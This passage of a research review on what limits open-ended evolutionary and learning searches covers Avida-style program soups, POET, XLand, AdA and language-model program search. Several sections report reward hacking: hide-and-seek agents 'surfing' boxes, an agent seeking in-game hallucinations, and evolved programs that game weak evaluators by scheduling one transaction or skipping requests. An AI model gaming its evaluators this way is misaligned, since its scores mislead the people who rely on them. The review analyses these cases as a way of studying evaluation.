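Both Avida experiments began with a hand-written program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random bytes and no score. Its "soup" contained 131,072 programs of 64 bytes (512 bits), the same length as the toy search's genome. The programs were in a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language, in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end and ran each pair as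 one program for at most 8,192 steps. The instructions could overwrite any part of the pair. The computer then separated the halves and returned them to the soup.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. If every program takes part once per round, that is about a billion interactions, roughly the number of trials in the toy search. Nobody had asked for copying or rewarded it, so a designer cannot rule out an ability just because the evaluator doesn't test for it. But copying is a special case because a program that copies itself becomes more common without any evaluator, whereas a program that sorts lists would have had no such advantage.

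Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. The soup behaved much the same without random mutations. Copiers took over within the first 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs, which suggests that few were there at the start.

Some of the same researchers later questioned this. They had originally detected copiers only once the soup was full of them. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a new test that identifies a single copier by running it next to random bytes for five generations and checking how much of it survives. They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first one:

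| Source of programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup found copiers about six times as fast as uniform random sampling. Random sampling with more instructions was faster still. Adding the byte 64 also helped, because it lets a program more easily start writing exactly 64 bytes away, where its partner begins. A person who understood the language made these choices, so they are imported information. Sampling a whole new program changes far more bytes than an interaction does, but a process that altered only one byte in 200 at each step also found copiers faster than the soup when it used the distribution with more instructions and the byte 64. Interaction mattered once a copier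 had appeared, because a copier can spread only to programs it interacts with.

Uniform sampling directly measures the density of copiers, which the bound on blind search requires. About one random program in 29 million, or 2⁻²⁵, is a copier. A billion blind draws would therefore find about 34 copiers, although they would have essentially no chance of finding any one particular 512-bit program. A designer who considered only the size of the search space would have wrongly concluded that blind search could not find a copier.

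The density depends on the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, they never saw a copier arise. People have written copiers in SUBLEQ, but the shortest are much longer than those in the other languages.

### Longer genomes in a poor world

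A cap on genome length excludes most conceivable behaviours, but removing it may add nothing useful. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes and criticises a simple example that Arend Hintze built in 2019. Agents start at the centre of a grid and follow the route encoded in their genome, which is a sequence of left, right and forward commands. An agent earns points for each square it crosses, and earns more for squares that fewer other agents have crossed.

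Agents do well by going where others don't, so genomes keep getting longer and more varied. Hintze measured the genomes' complexity by their compressed file size, which grew exponentially. But the agents still only walk, and all the added information is about which way to turn. A genome of 1,000 patternless commands takes about 1,585 bits to describe, and a genome of 2,000 takes twice as many.

Hintze agreed that the behaviour was underwhelming and thought the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity. Taylor attributes the problem to the design of the world. Each command has one fixed meaning, and nothing can happen that a command doesn't directly specify. In a world with physics, genes can describe a body, and what the body does depends on how it interacts with the ground, water or another body. Taylor's example is Karl Sims's 1994 experiment, in which creatures evolved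 in a simulated physical world. The same genetic language can produce swimming or walking there, though it has no command for either.

In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), Taylor set out the framework behind this criticism and argued that a larger genome can specify a more complicated organism only if the additional genes can specify new traits. By this reasoning, Hintze's model was limited by its environment and by the traits its genes could specify, not by genome length.

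### Interacting limits and scaling laws

An experimenter can look for the binding limit by raising each limit separately. For Geb with a world length of 20 and a limit of 160 neurons, Channon's formula predicts that doubling the neuron limit would gain 0.06b and doubling the world length would gain 0.59b, so the world length is the binding limit.

Testing one limit at a time can also mislead. If both limits start at 20 and the experimenter keeps doubling only the number of neurons, complexity rises by 0.29b, then 0.18b, then 0.11b. Doubling the world length as well would restore the earlier rate of growth, but an experimenter who never tried this could mistake the slowdown for an absolute ceiling. In a search with more than two adjustable limits, the experimenter would have to test combinations of them. Run time is one of these limits, because a larger system may take longer to reach the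 level it can support.

Sometimes the limit that stops a search is one the experimenter added for convenience. Hash Chemistry is a family of models in which patterns compete on scores from a hash function, which gives each pattern a fixed but random-looking number. The original version capped the density of particles to keep the computation manageable. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (Sayama, 2024) reports that this cap had stopped patterns from growing indefinitely. A version without space didn't need the cap, and its patterns grew much larger. Larger patterns aren't more capable, though, because the scores are arbitrary.

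A scaling law measured carefully in one system may not hold in another. In Geb, a larger population helped as long as the neuron limit also rose. In Avida, the effect of population size changed direction between populations of 10 and 10,000 and depended on the ratio of insertions to deletions. *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* reports that larger populations reached higher plateaus up to about 1,000 organisms, above which population size made little difference.

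Extrapolation is risky within a single system too. Channon's measurements cover three doublings of each limit. Suppose that over that range complexity rises from 8 to 10, 12 and 14 genes, adding two per doubling. With 20 runs per setting, this logarithmic growth would be hard to distinguish from a power law that gives 8, 9.6, 11.6 and 14. After ten more doublings, the logarithmic law would give 34 genes and the power law about 90. Channon therefore uses "indefinitely scalable" to mean only that nobody has yet found an end to the growth.

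Growth can also change abruptly. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) studied a version of *Hash Chemistry* in which patterns of connected cells compete on a grid. The program chooses two competitors by picking two occupied cells at random, so a pattern with more cells is more likely to be chosen. On small grids, compact patterns usually win. On much larger grids, a pattern can by chance grow big enough that this advantage makes it grow further, and huge patterns then take over. This happened once in an earlier set of 1,800 runs on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and Horiguchi and Sayama excluded that run from their averages as an anomaly.

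## Experiments with generated environments

A search may stop improving because its environments offer nothing more to learn, because its compute has run out, or because its agents' networks are too small to learn more. These causes look alike on a graph of progress. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at Uber, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents in large numbers of generated environments, and some of their experiments help distinguish these causes.

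### Courses and robots that evolve together

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) ran Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) in a two-dimensional world where a two-legged robot crosses obstacle courses from left to right. Each course has its own controller, a neural network with about 2,800 adjustable weights. The search starts with one level course and one random controller, then repeats three steps.

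**Training.** The search makes 512 slightly altered copies of each controller, tests each copy on the course, and shifts the controller's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. A controller has solved its course when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230, which requires reasonably efficient walking.

**New courses.** Once a controller scores 200 or more on its course, the search can create variants of that course with, for example, wider gaps or higher stumps. It admits a variant only if the controller paired with it scores between 50 and 300. A lower score means the course is too hard to learn from, and a higher score means it is too easy. Among the courses that pass, the search gives priority to those least like earlier ones. It keeps up to 20 courses active and retires the oldest to make room.

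**Transfer.** At regular intervals, the search tests every controller on the other active courses, both as it is and after one step of training. If a controller from another course beats the current one, a copy of it replaces the current one.

In one run, a controller learned to move along level ground without fully standing up. This gait was a local optimum, which the search escaped by training on a harder course. It generated a variant of the level course with small stumps, where the crouching robot kept stumbling until further training taught it to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, the search moved the standing controller back to the level course, where it went on to score 349. The original controller reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

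Wang and colleagues then trained new controllers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same network and training method. On three courses that each had a single type of obstacle, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The robots walked up to the first serious obstacle and stopped, because falling costs 100 points. The network was large enough, since POET had found weights for it that solved the same courses, but direct training lacked the stepping stones that POET had used.

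Another comparison method started on level ground and gradually made the obstacles harder, towards those of the target course. It often succeeded on the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones. POET itself did much worse without transfer and solved none of the "extremely challenging" courses, which are those whose stumps, gaps and roughness are more than 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard test course, respectively.

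An experimenter who had estimated the robot's ceiling from direct training would therefore have set it far too low. But the comparison favors POET in two ways. All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so the experiment doesn't show that it could solve a course chosen in advance. The gradual method also received only as much training as POET had used on the target's own line of ancestors. A POET run trains up to 20 controllers at once and can transfer any of them to another course, so the full run used more training than that.

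### A wider range of courses

The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), replaced the few numbers that describe a course with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The courses start out flat or sloping and can become more intricate as mutations add nodes and connections to the network. In theory the network can produce any ground profile at any resolution, but it can't describe a tunnel or a moving platform because it returns a single fixed height for each position.

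The new courses needed a new measure of novelty, since the old one compared the numbers for gaps and stumps. Enhanced POET compares how courses rank the controllers, and a course is novel if its ranking is unlike those of other courses. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and may come last on level ground but first on a course with high stumps.

To measure progress, the researchers counted the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

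- It is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every controller that the run has produced so far.
- The search eventually solves it.

A course that any old controller can already cross with ease therefore doesn't count, and neither does an impossible one.

At first the two versions scored about equally. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's count rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 iterations, with a slight slowdown after 30,000. These curves are medians of five runs. The runs described in the two papers used the following resources:

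| | POET (2019) | Enhanced POET (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations per run | up to 25,200 | 60,000 |
| Courses active at once | 20 | 40 |
| Simulated walks for training, at most | 260 million | 1.2 billion |
| Processor cores | 256 | 750 |
| Duration | about 10 days | about 12 days |
| Core-hours | 61,000 | 216,000 |

An Enhanced POET run therefore makes about as many trials as the toy search with its 512-bit genome.

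The original had compute left when its count stopped rising, so compute wasn't the limit. The researchers attribute the plateau to the narrow encoding, which could not produce any more new courses. Their comparison can't prove this, because the enhanced version also had the new measure of novelty and a stricter rule for transfer. But they also tested each of these changes separately with the old encoding, and neither affected the variety or difficulty of the courses. The new measure increased computation by about 82 per cent, and the stricter rule reduced it by about 20 per cent. The encoding is therefore the most likely explanation for the plateau.

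The later slowdown in Enhanced POET seems to have a different cause. According to Wang and colleagues, harder courses take longer to learn, and a course can't have offspring until its controller scores well. They don't publish the measurements behind this, but the original POET showed the same pattern. It took about 640 iterations to solve courses that exceeded one of the three difficulty thresholds, and about 2,180 to solve those that exceeded all three. Richer courses removed one limit, and the search was then limited by its compute budget.

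Even with unlimited compute, the count would probably stop rising eventually. Wang and colleagues expect the search to run out of courses that this robot can physically cross. A wider encoding cannot remove that limit, because the robot's legs and the simulated gravity set it.

ANNECS also counts courses rather than skills. The ground can be shaped in endlessly many ways, so the count could in principle keep rising while the robots learned little. To check whether the courses became harder, the researchers took one difficult course each from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and gave two other training methods the same budget that POET had used. These methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on middle and late ones. However, most controllers did badly on courses very different from their own, so a run that solves hundreds of courses doesn't contain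 one robot that can cross them all. A larger network might produce such a robot, but neither study varied the controller's size.

### Agents that face unfamiliar levels

A designer who trains a single agent for many environments needs to know whether it has learned a general skill or memorised the environments it practised on. In 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, to test this and to measure how much experience an agent needs. A random seed determines the layout, appearance and starting positions of each level, so every game has a practically endless supply of levels.

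*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard procedure. In the easy version, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, and in the hard version, on 500 levels for 200 million steps. The experimenter then tests the agent on levels drawn from the game's full range. In all 16 games, agents trained with standard methods do significantly worse on the test levels than on the training levels.

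An agent practices for 125,000 steps per level in the easy version and 400,000 in the hard one, which is ample time to learn the peculiarities of each level. More practice on the same levels may raise its training score without helping it elsewhere. The generator could easily supply more levels, so the limit comes from the experimenter's choice of 200 or 500. Looking only at training scores would lead a designer to overestimate what the agent can do on new levels, while looking only at test scores might lead them to mistake a shortage of levels for a limit of the network.

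### XLand

XLand, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, varies the rules of the game as well as the level. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a three-dimensional world with ramps, platforms and movable objects. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a choice of opponents or partners. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent without being seen.

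Landscapes of nine by nine tiles can take more than 10¹⁶ forms, and there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games. But specifying one landscape and one game takes only about 176 bits, so by the generator bound this variety adds little to the description length of the best policy. All the games also use the same three colours, four shapes, and small set of relations, such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing".

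Most randomly chosen tasks are useless for training because they are much too easy or much too hard. XLand therefore tests each proposed task with ten attempts by the agent and ten by a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if the agent does better than the random player but hasn't mastered the task. The best agent of each generation helps train the next generation and joins its pool of opponents.

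After five generations, the final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the test tasks, none of which it had trained on, and in every test task that people could solve. It could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having practised them. Earning some reward is a low standard, though, because the agent only has to meet the goal at one of a game's 900 time steps. A stricter measure is the score that the agent exceeds on 90 per cent of tasks, relative to a reference score for each task. This score rose from 23 per cent after the second generation to 82 per cent after the fifth. Part of this rise came from a change in the reward, because the first two generations trained mainly to explore.

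Agents needed more than XLand's variety to learn these skills. In one experiment, agents trained from scratch with both the task filter and the exploration reward earned some reward in 84 per cent of tasks after 16 billion steps, which takes about four days at the reported speed. Without these aids, agents with the same network in the same world learned nothing useful. The choice of training tasks therefore limits the process, as does the budget of any real run, although Stooke and colleagues say that its only limits are the expressiveness of the environments and the agent's network.

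### AdA

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, learned in an extended version of XLand that had simple rules for how objects interact. For example, two objects that touch may be replaced by a different one. The agent often can't see these rules, so it has to experiment, remember what happened and do better on its next attempt. Its network's weights stay fixed during a test, so all its learning takes place in its memory. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players.

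The DeepMind team varied several resources one at a time:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Network size | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially with the larger network |
| 6 million to 265 million weights in the main part of the network | Number of training steps | Larger networks scored higher, roughly following a power law |
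| Simpler or more complex tasks | Number of tasks in the pool | Low complexity could limit the benefit of a larger network |
| Random tasks or tasks near the limit of the agent's ability | Task pool | Selected tasks gave much higher scores |
| Training from scratch or with a teacher's help | Network size and total experience | The teacher's help gave much higher scores |

The results resemble those from Geb, where raising one limit helped more if the other rose too. A larger network benefited more from a larger pool, but it benefited little from simple tasks. However, the team ran each comparison with only one random seed, after finding little variation between seeds. It also tested agents from the simpler and more complex worlds on separate sets of tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

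AdA's main training run took 100 billion steps, and a single attempt lasts at least 75, so it could have tried at most about 1.3 billion of the 25 billion tasks, or 5 per cent. The size of the pool must therefore have helped in some way other than keeping AdA from running out of tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games, and the larger one 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. An agent that samples from the larger pool meets more distinct landscapes and rules, even if it never sees most of their combinations.

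The plateau Hughes and colleagues describe also may not have been a ceiling. The DeepMind team reports that the agent was still improving after five weeks of training on 64 of Google's specialised chips, including a week for the teacher. Its progress had slowed, which is hard to distinguish from a plateau, as with the bacteria and Avida. The largest network also wasn't always the best choice for a given amount of compute, because each of its steps takes more compute. So when compute is fixed, it can be the binding limit even though a larger network would eventually do better.

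The experiment with a teacher gives another reason not to infer a ceiling from one learning curve. The team trained a network, then used it to teach a new network of the same size. The new network did much better than the first would have done with the same total experience. Both had the same environment and number of weights, so neither factor could have caused the first network's lower score. The team thinks that early training leaves a network with harmful habits, which a new network avoids by starting with a teacher.

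One of AdA's failures does suggest a limit in the environment. In one hand-designed task, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. People could do this but AdA couldn't, and situations that require it are extremely rare in XLand. Even a pool of 25 billion tasks may contain hardly any examples of a simple skill. This is better evidence than the slowing average that the training tasks lacked something AdA needed, although the team didn't test this by adding more such tasks and training again.

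### Hide-and-seek

In XLand and POET, a program supplies new tasks. The agents' opponents can also supply them, as in the 2019 hide-and-seek study *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One team hides and the other seeks in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The agents received no reward for touching these objects, yet they developed as many as six strategies in succession, each of which pressured the other team to counter it.

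The hiders took about 25 million episodes to learn to protect themselves by rearranging their surroundings with the available objects. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to push a ramp to the shelter and climb in. An experimenter who had stopped after 50 million episodes would not have seen the ramp strategy, although the simulator had allowed it from the beginning. The study found that scale was critical for reaching the later stages. Compute was therefore the binding limit on a short run, even though the game's rules and objects were far simpler than XLand's.

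### What a simulator permits

Later in the hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers found a trick the designers had not thought of. They used a ramp to get on top of a box and then "surfed" the box to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents drag a box while standing on it, which people can't do with a real crate.

The trick shows that an absolute ceiling on what agents can do has to follow from the simulator's code, not from a description of what the code should do. A designer might reason that the seekers cannot enter a shelter if its walls are too high to jump and no ramp is near. This is correct for the game the designer had in mind, but the agents learned in the game the program defined, which allowed at least one other way to travel. The bound on description length still holds, because it counts the actual program, including its errors.

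*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such surprises from several branches of machine learning, 16 of them newly recorded from the scientists involved. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game, which made it appear to have succeeded. As with the surfed box, the game allowed a route to reward that its users hadn't intended. A collection of memorable cases can't show how often such surprises happen.

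Even an environment whose program has no errors can allow skills that its programmers did not foresee. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of the creators of AlphaGo, on its successor AlphaGo Zero. Go players have worked out standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board over centuries. During 40 days of training against itself, AlphaGo Zero found all the sequences that people played, then dropped some of them in favour of new ones, which human professionals have since adopted. The programmers knew the short, fixed rules completely but could not have listed the strategies that those rules allowed.

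Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both discoveries and exploits. A designer can repair the simulator after each exploit, but the next search then runs in a slightly different environment whose other exploits are equally unknown. A short run without exploits is weak evidence that none exist, since the seekers took 100 million episodes to find even the ordinary use of ramps.

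This problem grows if the search can write new simulators. A language model can write an entire environment as program code, including its physics and scoring rules. The environments no longer have to fit one fixed encoding, such as POET's list of gaps and stumps, and the model's knowledge of games and physics enters the search as imported information. POET's admission test would still work, because it needs only the agents' scores. But it checks only whether a task is too easy or too hard, so an exploit that gives a moderate score would pass even if the agents weren't doing what the task's description says. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their recent cases that building systems on such models hasn't removed these failures and can make them worse. A designer who wants to derive a ceiling from the environments' code would have to analyse each one, and the search may admit thousands that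 no person has read.

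## Observed limits of program search driven by language models

A language model can write a search's candidate programs as well as its environments. Random mutation usually damages a program, but a model trained on a great deal of human code makes many sensible changes, so a search built on one can find useful programs in a few hundred trials instead of a billion. Researchers can repeat such short runs dozens of times, and they have begun to measure how far a search usually gets on a given budget.

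### The loop

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, the best-known of these systems, in 2025. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEvolve keeps programs in a database split into separate populations, called islands. In each cycle it picks a high-scoring parent program, has a language model edit it, runs the new program in isolation and records its scores. If a task has several scores, AlphaEvolve keeps changing which one it uses to pick parents, so programs with different strengths survive.

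One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to pack 26 circles into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.635, and later systems have gone only very slightly higher. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, point out that such figures are hard to compare. A run of ShinkaEvolve takes about 150 model calls, while a run of ThetaEvolve processes 204,800 candidates. Most papers report only the best of an unstated number of runs. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, is an exception, with a reported success rate of four runs in 140. An upper bound has to cover the best run, but without the number of runs, nobody can tell how much compute it took to get that result.

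These searches can find programs that are themselves general problem-solvers. Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve's method to find algorithms that play many different games by looking ahead through possible moves. They tested these algorithms against 15 established ones in more than 400 game environments, including games that the search had not used. The discovered algorithm they examined most closely ranked first in all four groups of tests. However, the designers had asked for an optimiser and supplied its overall structure, so the search only had to fill in parts such as the rule for choosing which move to examine next.

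### Programs that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the loop to the program that does the editing. Each candidate is a coding agent, a program that calls a language model and uses tools to change code. An agent from the archive edits its own code to produce a child, which takes a coding test and joins the archive. An agent that codes better should also be better at editing itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80 iterations raised the share of problems solved on the Polyglot coding benchmark from 14 to 31 per cent.

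In the original machine, a fixed procedure written by people determines what each agent should try to improve. Zhang and colleagues made this procedure part of the code the agent can edit. On Polyglot, the new version improved from 8 to 27 per cent, also in 80 iterations. It did better than the original on other kinds of task. After 100 iterations, it predicted whether conferences had accepted a paper with 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 63 per cent for a reviewing program designed by people. The first agent scored zero only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning the format.

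The agents also learned habits, such as keeping notes on which changes had worked, that helped them improve at other tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the editing procedure from earlier runs to build agents that grade answers to mathematical Olympiad problems. Within 50 iterations it produced agents with a median accuracy of 62 per cent, while those built by the original procedure scored zero. But when both procedures could keep improving for 200 iterations, the one from earlier runs reached 64 per cent and the original 61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, learning how to improve clearly made the search faster, but did not clearly raise the accuracy it reached.

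The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed throughout, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown unbounded or accelerating improvement. These parts limit the agents only as long as the agents can't edit them. The same is true of the capacity caps on self-modifying agents.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the scoring evolve too. Its search evolves coding agents alongside reviewers that judge the agents' code. A new reviewer replaces the current one only if it does better on examples whose correct verdicts are known. The search then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar tasks solved on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, by three programs that all call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The columns show how much reasoning the model was set to do. Both searches used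 the low setting.

| Program around the model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standard program | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Best from a search with fixed scoring | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| Best from the search with evolving reviewers | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

The search with fixed scoring stopped finding better agents partway through, while the search without fixed scoring kept improving. Both used the same model, so the model did not cause the first search to stall. The search's advantage over the standard program falls from 13.3 points at low reasoning effort to 2.7 at high effort, so much of its gain could also come from letting the model reason for longer.

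Iacob and colleagues measure search effort in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and count each written token five times because written tokens cost more. In a similar experiment on writing scientific papers, after 45 million tokens the search had found a writer whose papers a panel of automated reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the time. After 222 million tokens the rate was 40.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

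### A smooth curve of score against compute

Xing and colleagues provide the best evidence that a budget can predict what such a search will achieve. They used five models: four sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The models wrote programs for three geometry problems:

- **Circle packing** is the problem with 26 circles that AlphaEvolve worked on.
- **Point spreading** asks for 16 points in a plane whose smallest distance is as large as possible relative to their largest.
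- **The Heilbronn problem** asks for 11 points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

A score of 1 equals the best published result. Budgets ranged from 8 to 512 model calls, or from 8 to 128 for the two smallest models, and the researchers ran each setting with ten random seeds. For the Heilbronn problem, they report results only for Qwen3 8B and Llama.

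In each generation, the model wrote N variants of the best program so far. A run of T generations therefore used T × N calls. With 512 calls, a run could range from one generation of 512 variants to 512 generations of one variant each. For each budget, Xing and colleagues averaged the ten runs at every split between T and N that they tried and kept the highest average.

These best averages rise smoothly with compute. Larger models score higher for the same number of calls, but each call takes more operations. When scores are plotted against operations instead of calls, the three larger Qwen3 models follow nearly the same curve on point spreading, and the 8B and 14B models do so on circle packing until they approach the best published score. A designer could therefore measure the curve with a small model and use it to estimate what a somewhat larger one would achieve with the same compute.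 The curve was also smooth in a further test, where the search evolved written instructions for a model that answers questions.

However, the curve describes average results, not the rare ones that concern a safety bound. At 95 per cent confidence, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent.

### Depth and breadth

Xing and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the score V depends on the split:

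log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N.

Here 1 − V is the gap to the best published result. The coefficients a and b are negative, so both more generations and more variants per generation narrow the gap. If c is also negative, increasing either one makes the other more effective, and a balanced split between them narrows the gap most.

For Qwen3 8B on point spreading, the coefficients are β₀ = −0.590, a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106, with natural logarithms. With 512 calls, the formula predicts a score of 0.85 for one long chain, 0.91 for a single generation and 0.96 for 16 generations of 32. The measured averages were 0.82 for the chain, 0.94 for the single generation and 0.96 for the best split. On circle packing, c is indistinguishable from zero, and the split matters less. With 64 calls, the same model should score 0.92 with a chain, 0.91 with eight generations of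 eight and 0.88 with a single generation.

A simpler formula that uses only the total number of calls explains about three quarters of the variation on these two problems. Adding the split raises this to between 79 and 92 per cent. Xing and colleagues call the formula a description and not a predictive law, because its coefficients must be refitted for every model and problem.

Extrapolating the formula is risky. For 1,024 calls on point spreading, it predicts that the best split will score about 0.97. But the 8B model's best average, 0.960, is just below 0.9603, the highest score possible for an arrangement with five points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one. A run that has settled on this arrangement must find a different one to improve, however smooth the curve has been so far. The 14B model averaged 0.98, so this kind of search can find better arrangements.

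The formula also can't describe a search that beats the best published result. The scale sets that result at V = 1, so a better one would make 1 − V negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. In a later experiment by Xing and colleagues, one method's average exceeded 1, reaching 1.0003 on circle packing.

### When the model can't do the task

Both the shared curve and the formula depend on the model being able to do the task. To check whether repeated refinement helped, Xing and colleagues compared the best split with a single generation, then shuffled the results among the splits to see how often chance alone would produce as large a gain. With the 1.7B model, refinement made no detectable difference on either problem. The 4B model gained 0.21 on point spreading, clearly more than expected by chance, but its gain on circle packing was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

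A model's size alone doesn't determine whether it is capable enough. On the Heilbronn problem with 512 calls, refinement raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.34 to 0.67, while Llama, with about as many weights, improved only from 0.05 to 0.25. On circle packing, Llama scored 0.84 with a single generation and gained nothing from refinement. The formula fitted these results poorly even though 0.84 is a respectable score, so the formula may partly describe how Qwen3 models edit programs.

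Scores in individual runs rise much less smoothly than the averages, because progress depends on which kind of program a run settles on. For circle packing, Qwen3 8B wrote two kinds: programs that place the circles in rows by hand, which never scored above about 0.89, and programs that call a standard optimisation routine to adjust the circles, which can reach 1. One run produced only hand-placed arrangements for 437 generations, and its score was stuck at 0.82 for more than the last hundred. In generation 438 the model called the optimisation routine, and the score jumped to 0.98. Someone who stopped the run at generation 430 would have mistaken the limit of one kind of program for the limit of the search. The flat stretches in Avida can be misread in the same way.

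On point spreading, the same routine tended to get stuck at poor arrangements. One run that adopted it early stayed at 0.67 for its last 504 generations.

Xing and colleagues therefore divided the same 512 calls among ten parallel runs. After each call, a rule for balancing exploration against exploitation selected the run to receive the next one, usually favouring those with high scores. On the Heilbronn problem, the best version raised Qwen3 8B's average to 0.87, with a standard error of 0.17, compared with 0.68 for a single run using the same model, prompt and evaluator. The smooth curve is thus an upper limit only for the simple search that produced it, and allocating the same number of calls differently can exceed it.

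### Forty runs instead of one

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, tested how much conclusions depend on the number of runs. They ran three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times each on five problems, with 200 iterations per run and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the model. From these runs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs or iterations.

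The ranking of the methods changed with the budget. On Cloudcast, a problem about sending data cheaply to many destinations, the expected scores in thousandths were:

| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last among the methods after one run each but first after forty, so a designer who compared single runs would dismiss the method that gets furthest over many runs.

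The best way to divide a budget also differed between methods. With a tenth of the full budget for a problem about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Extra iterations sometimes brought no improvement, as when AdaEvolve reached its best result on another scheduling problem after 40 of its 200 iterations. An upper bound for a given budget therefore has to hold for every way of splitting it, and Oved and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to predict the best split without trying many.

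### A schedule with one transaction

That other problem asks for an order in which to run 100 database transactions so that they all finish as early as possible. The score is 10⁶/(1 + t), where t is the total finishing time over three sets of 100. EvoX's best program finished in 227 time units and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling only one transaction from each set and leaving out the other 99.

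OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 by leaving out about 45 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator accepted the schedule because it checked only that the transactions in it were in a valid order, not that all 300 were there.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. A researcher who picked three of the 40 runs at random would have had about a 15 per cent chance of including at least one that found it. Larger searches therefore find more flaws in an evaluator, as well as better programs.

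The limit on a search's score differs from the limit on the ability that the score is supposed to measure. One program scored 21,277 by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. A forecast based on legitimate schedulers would have put that score far out of reach, yet the program was useless as a scheduler. The flaw can also keep the search from improving real ability, because once such a program leads, no legitimate scheduler can outscore it. In the worst affected run, the 69 best distinct programs all exploited the flaw. A designer can treat a limit on scores as a limit on capability only if they know that the evaluator checks the whole task.

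Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) followed up in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* by rerunning the winning programs and checking their output. Three of the five evaluators had accepted programs that skipped most of the work. The request-scheduling evaluator would accept a program that served 2 per cent of requests. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem verify the circles and points directly, and the audit found no cheating among their 240 winners.

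When the evaluator is a language model, even a score earned without cheating can be hard to interpret. Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers judge papers written by the same program, and one accepted 1 per cent of them while another accepted 64 per cent. The more lenient reviewer also accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The researchers evolved a stricter reviewer by rewarding it for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. It treated both kinds of paper about equally, but agreed less often with the real decisions on human-written papers.

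### Evolution against plain sampling

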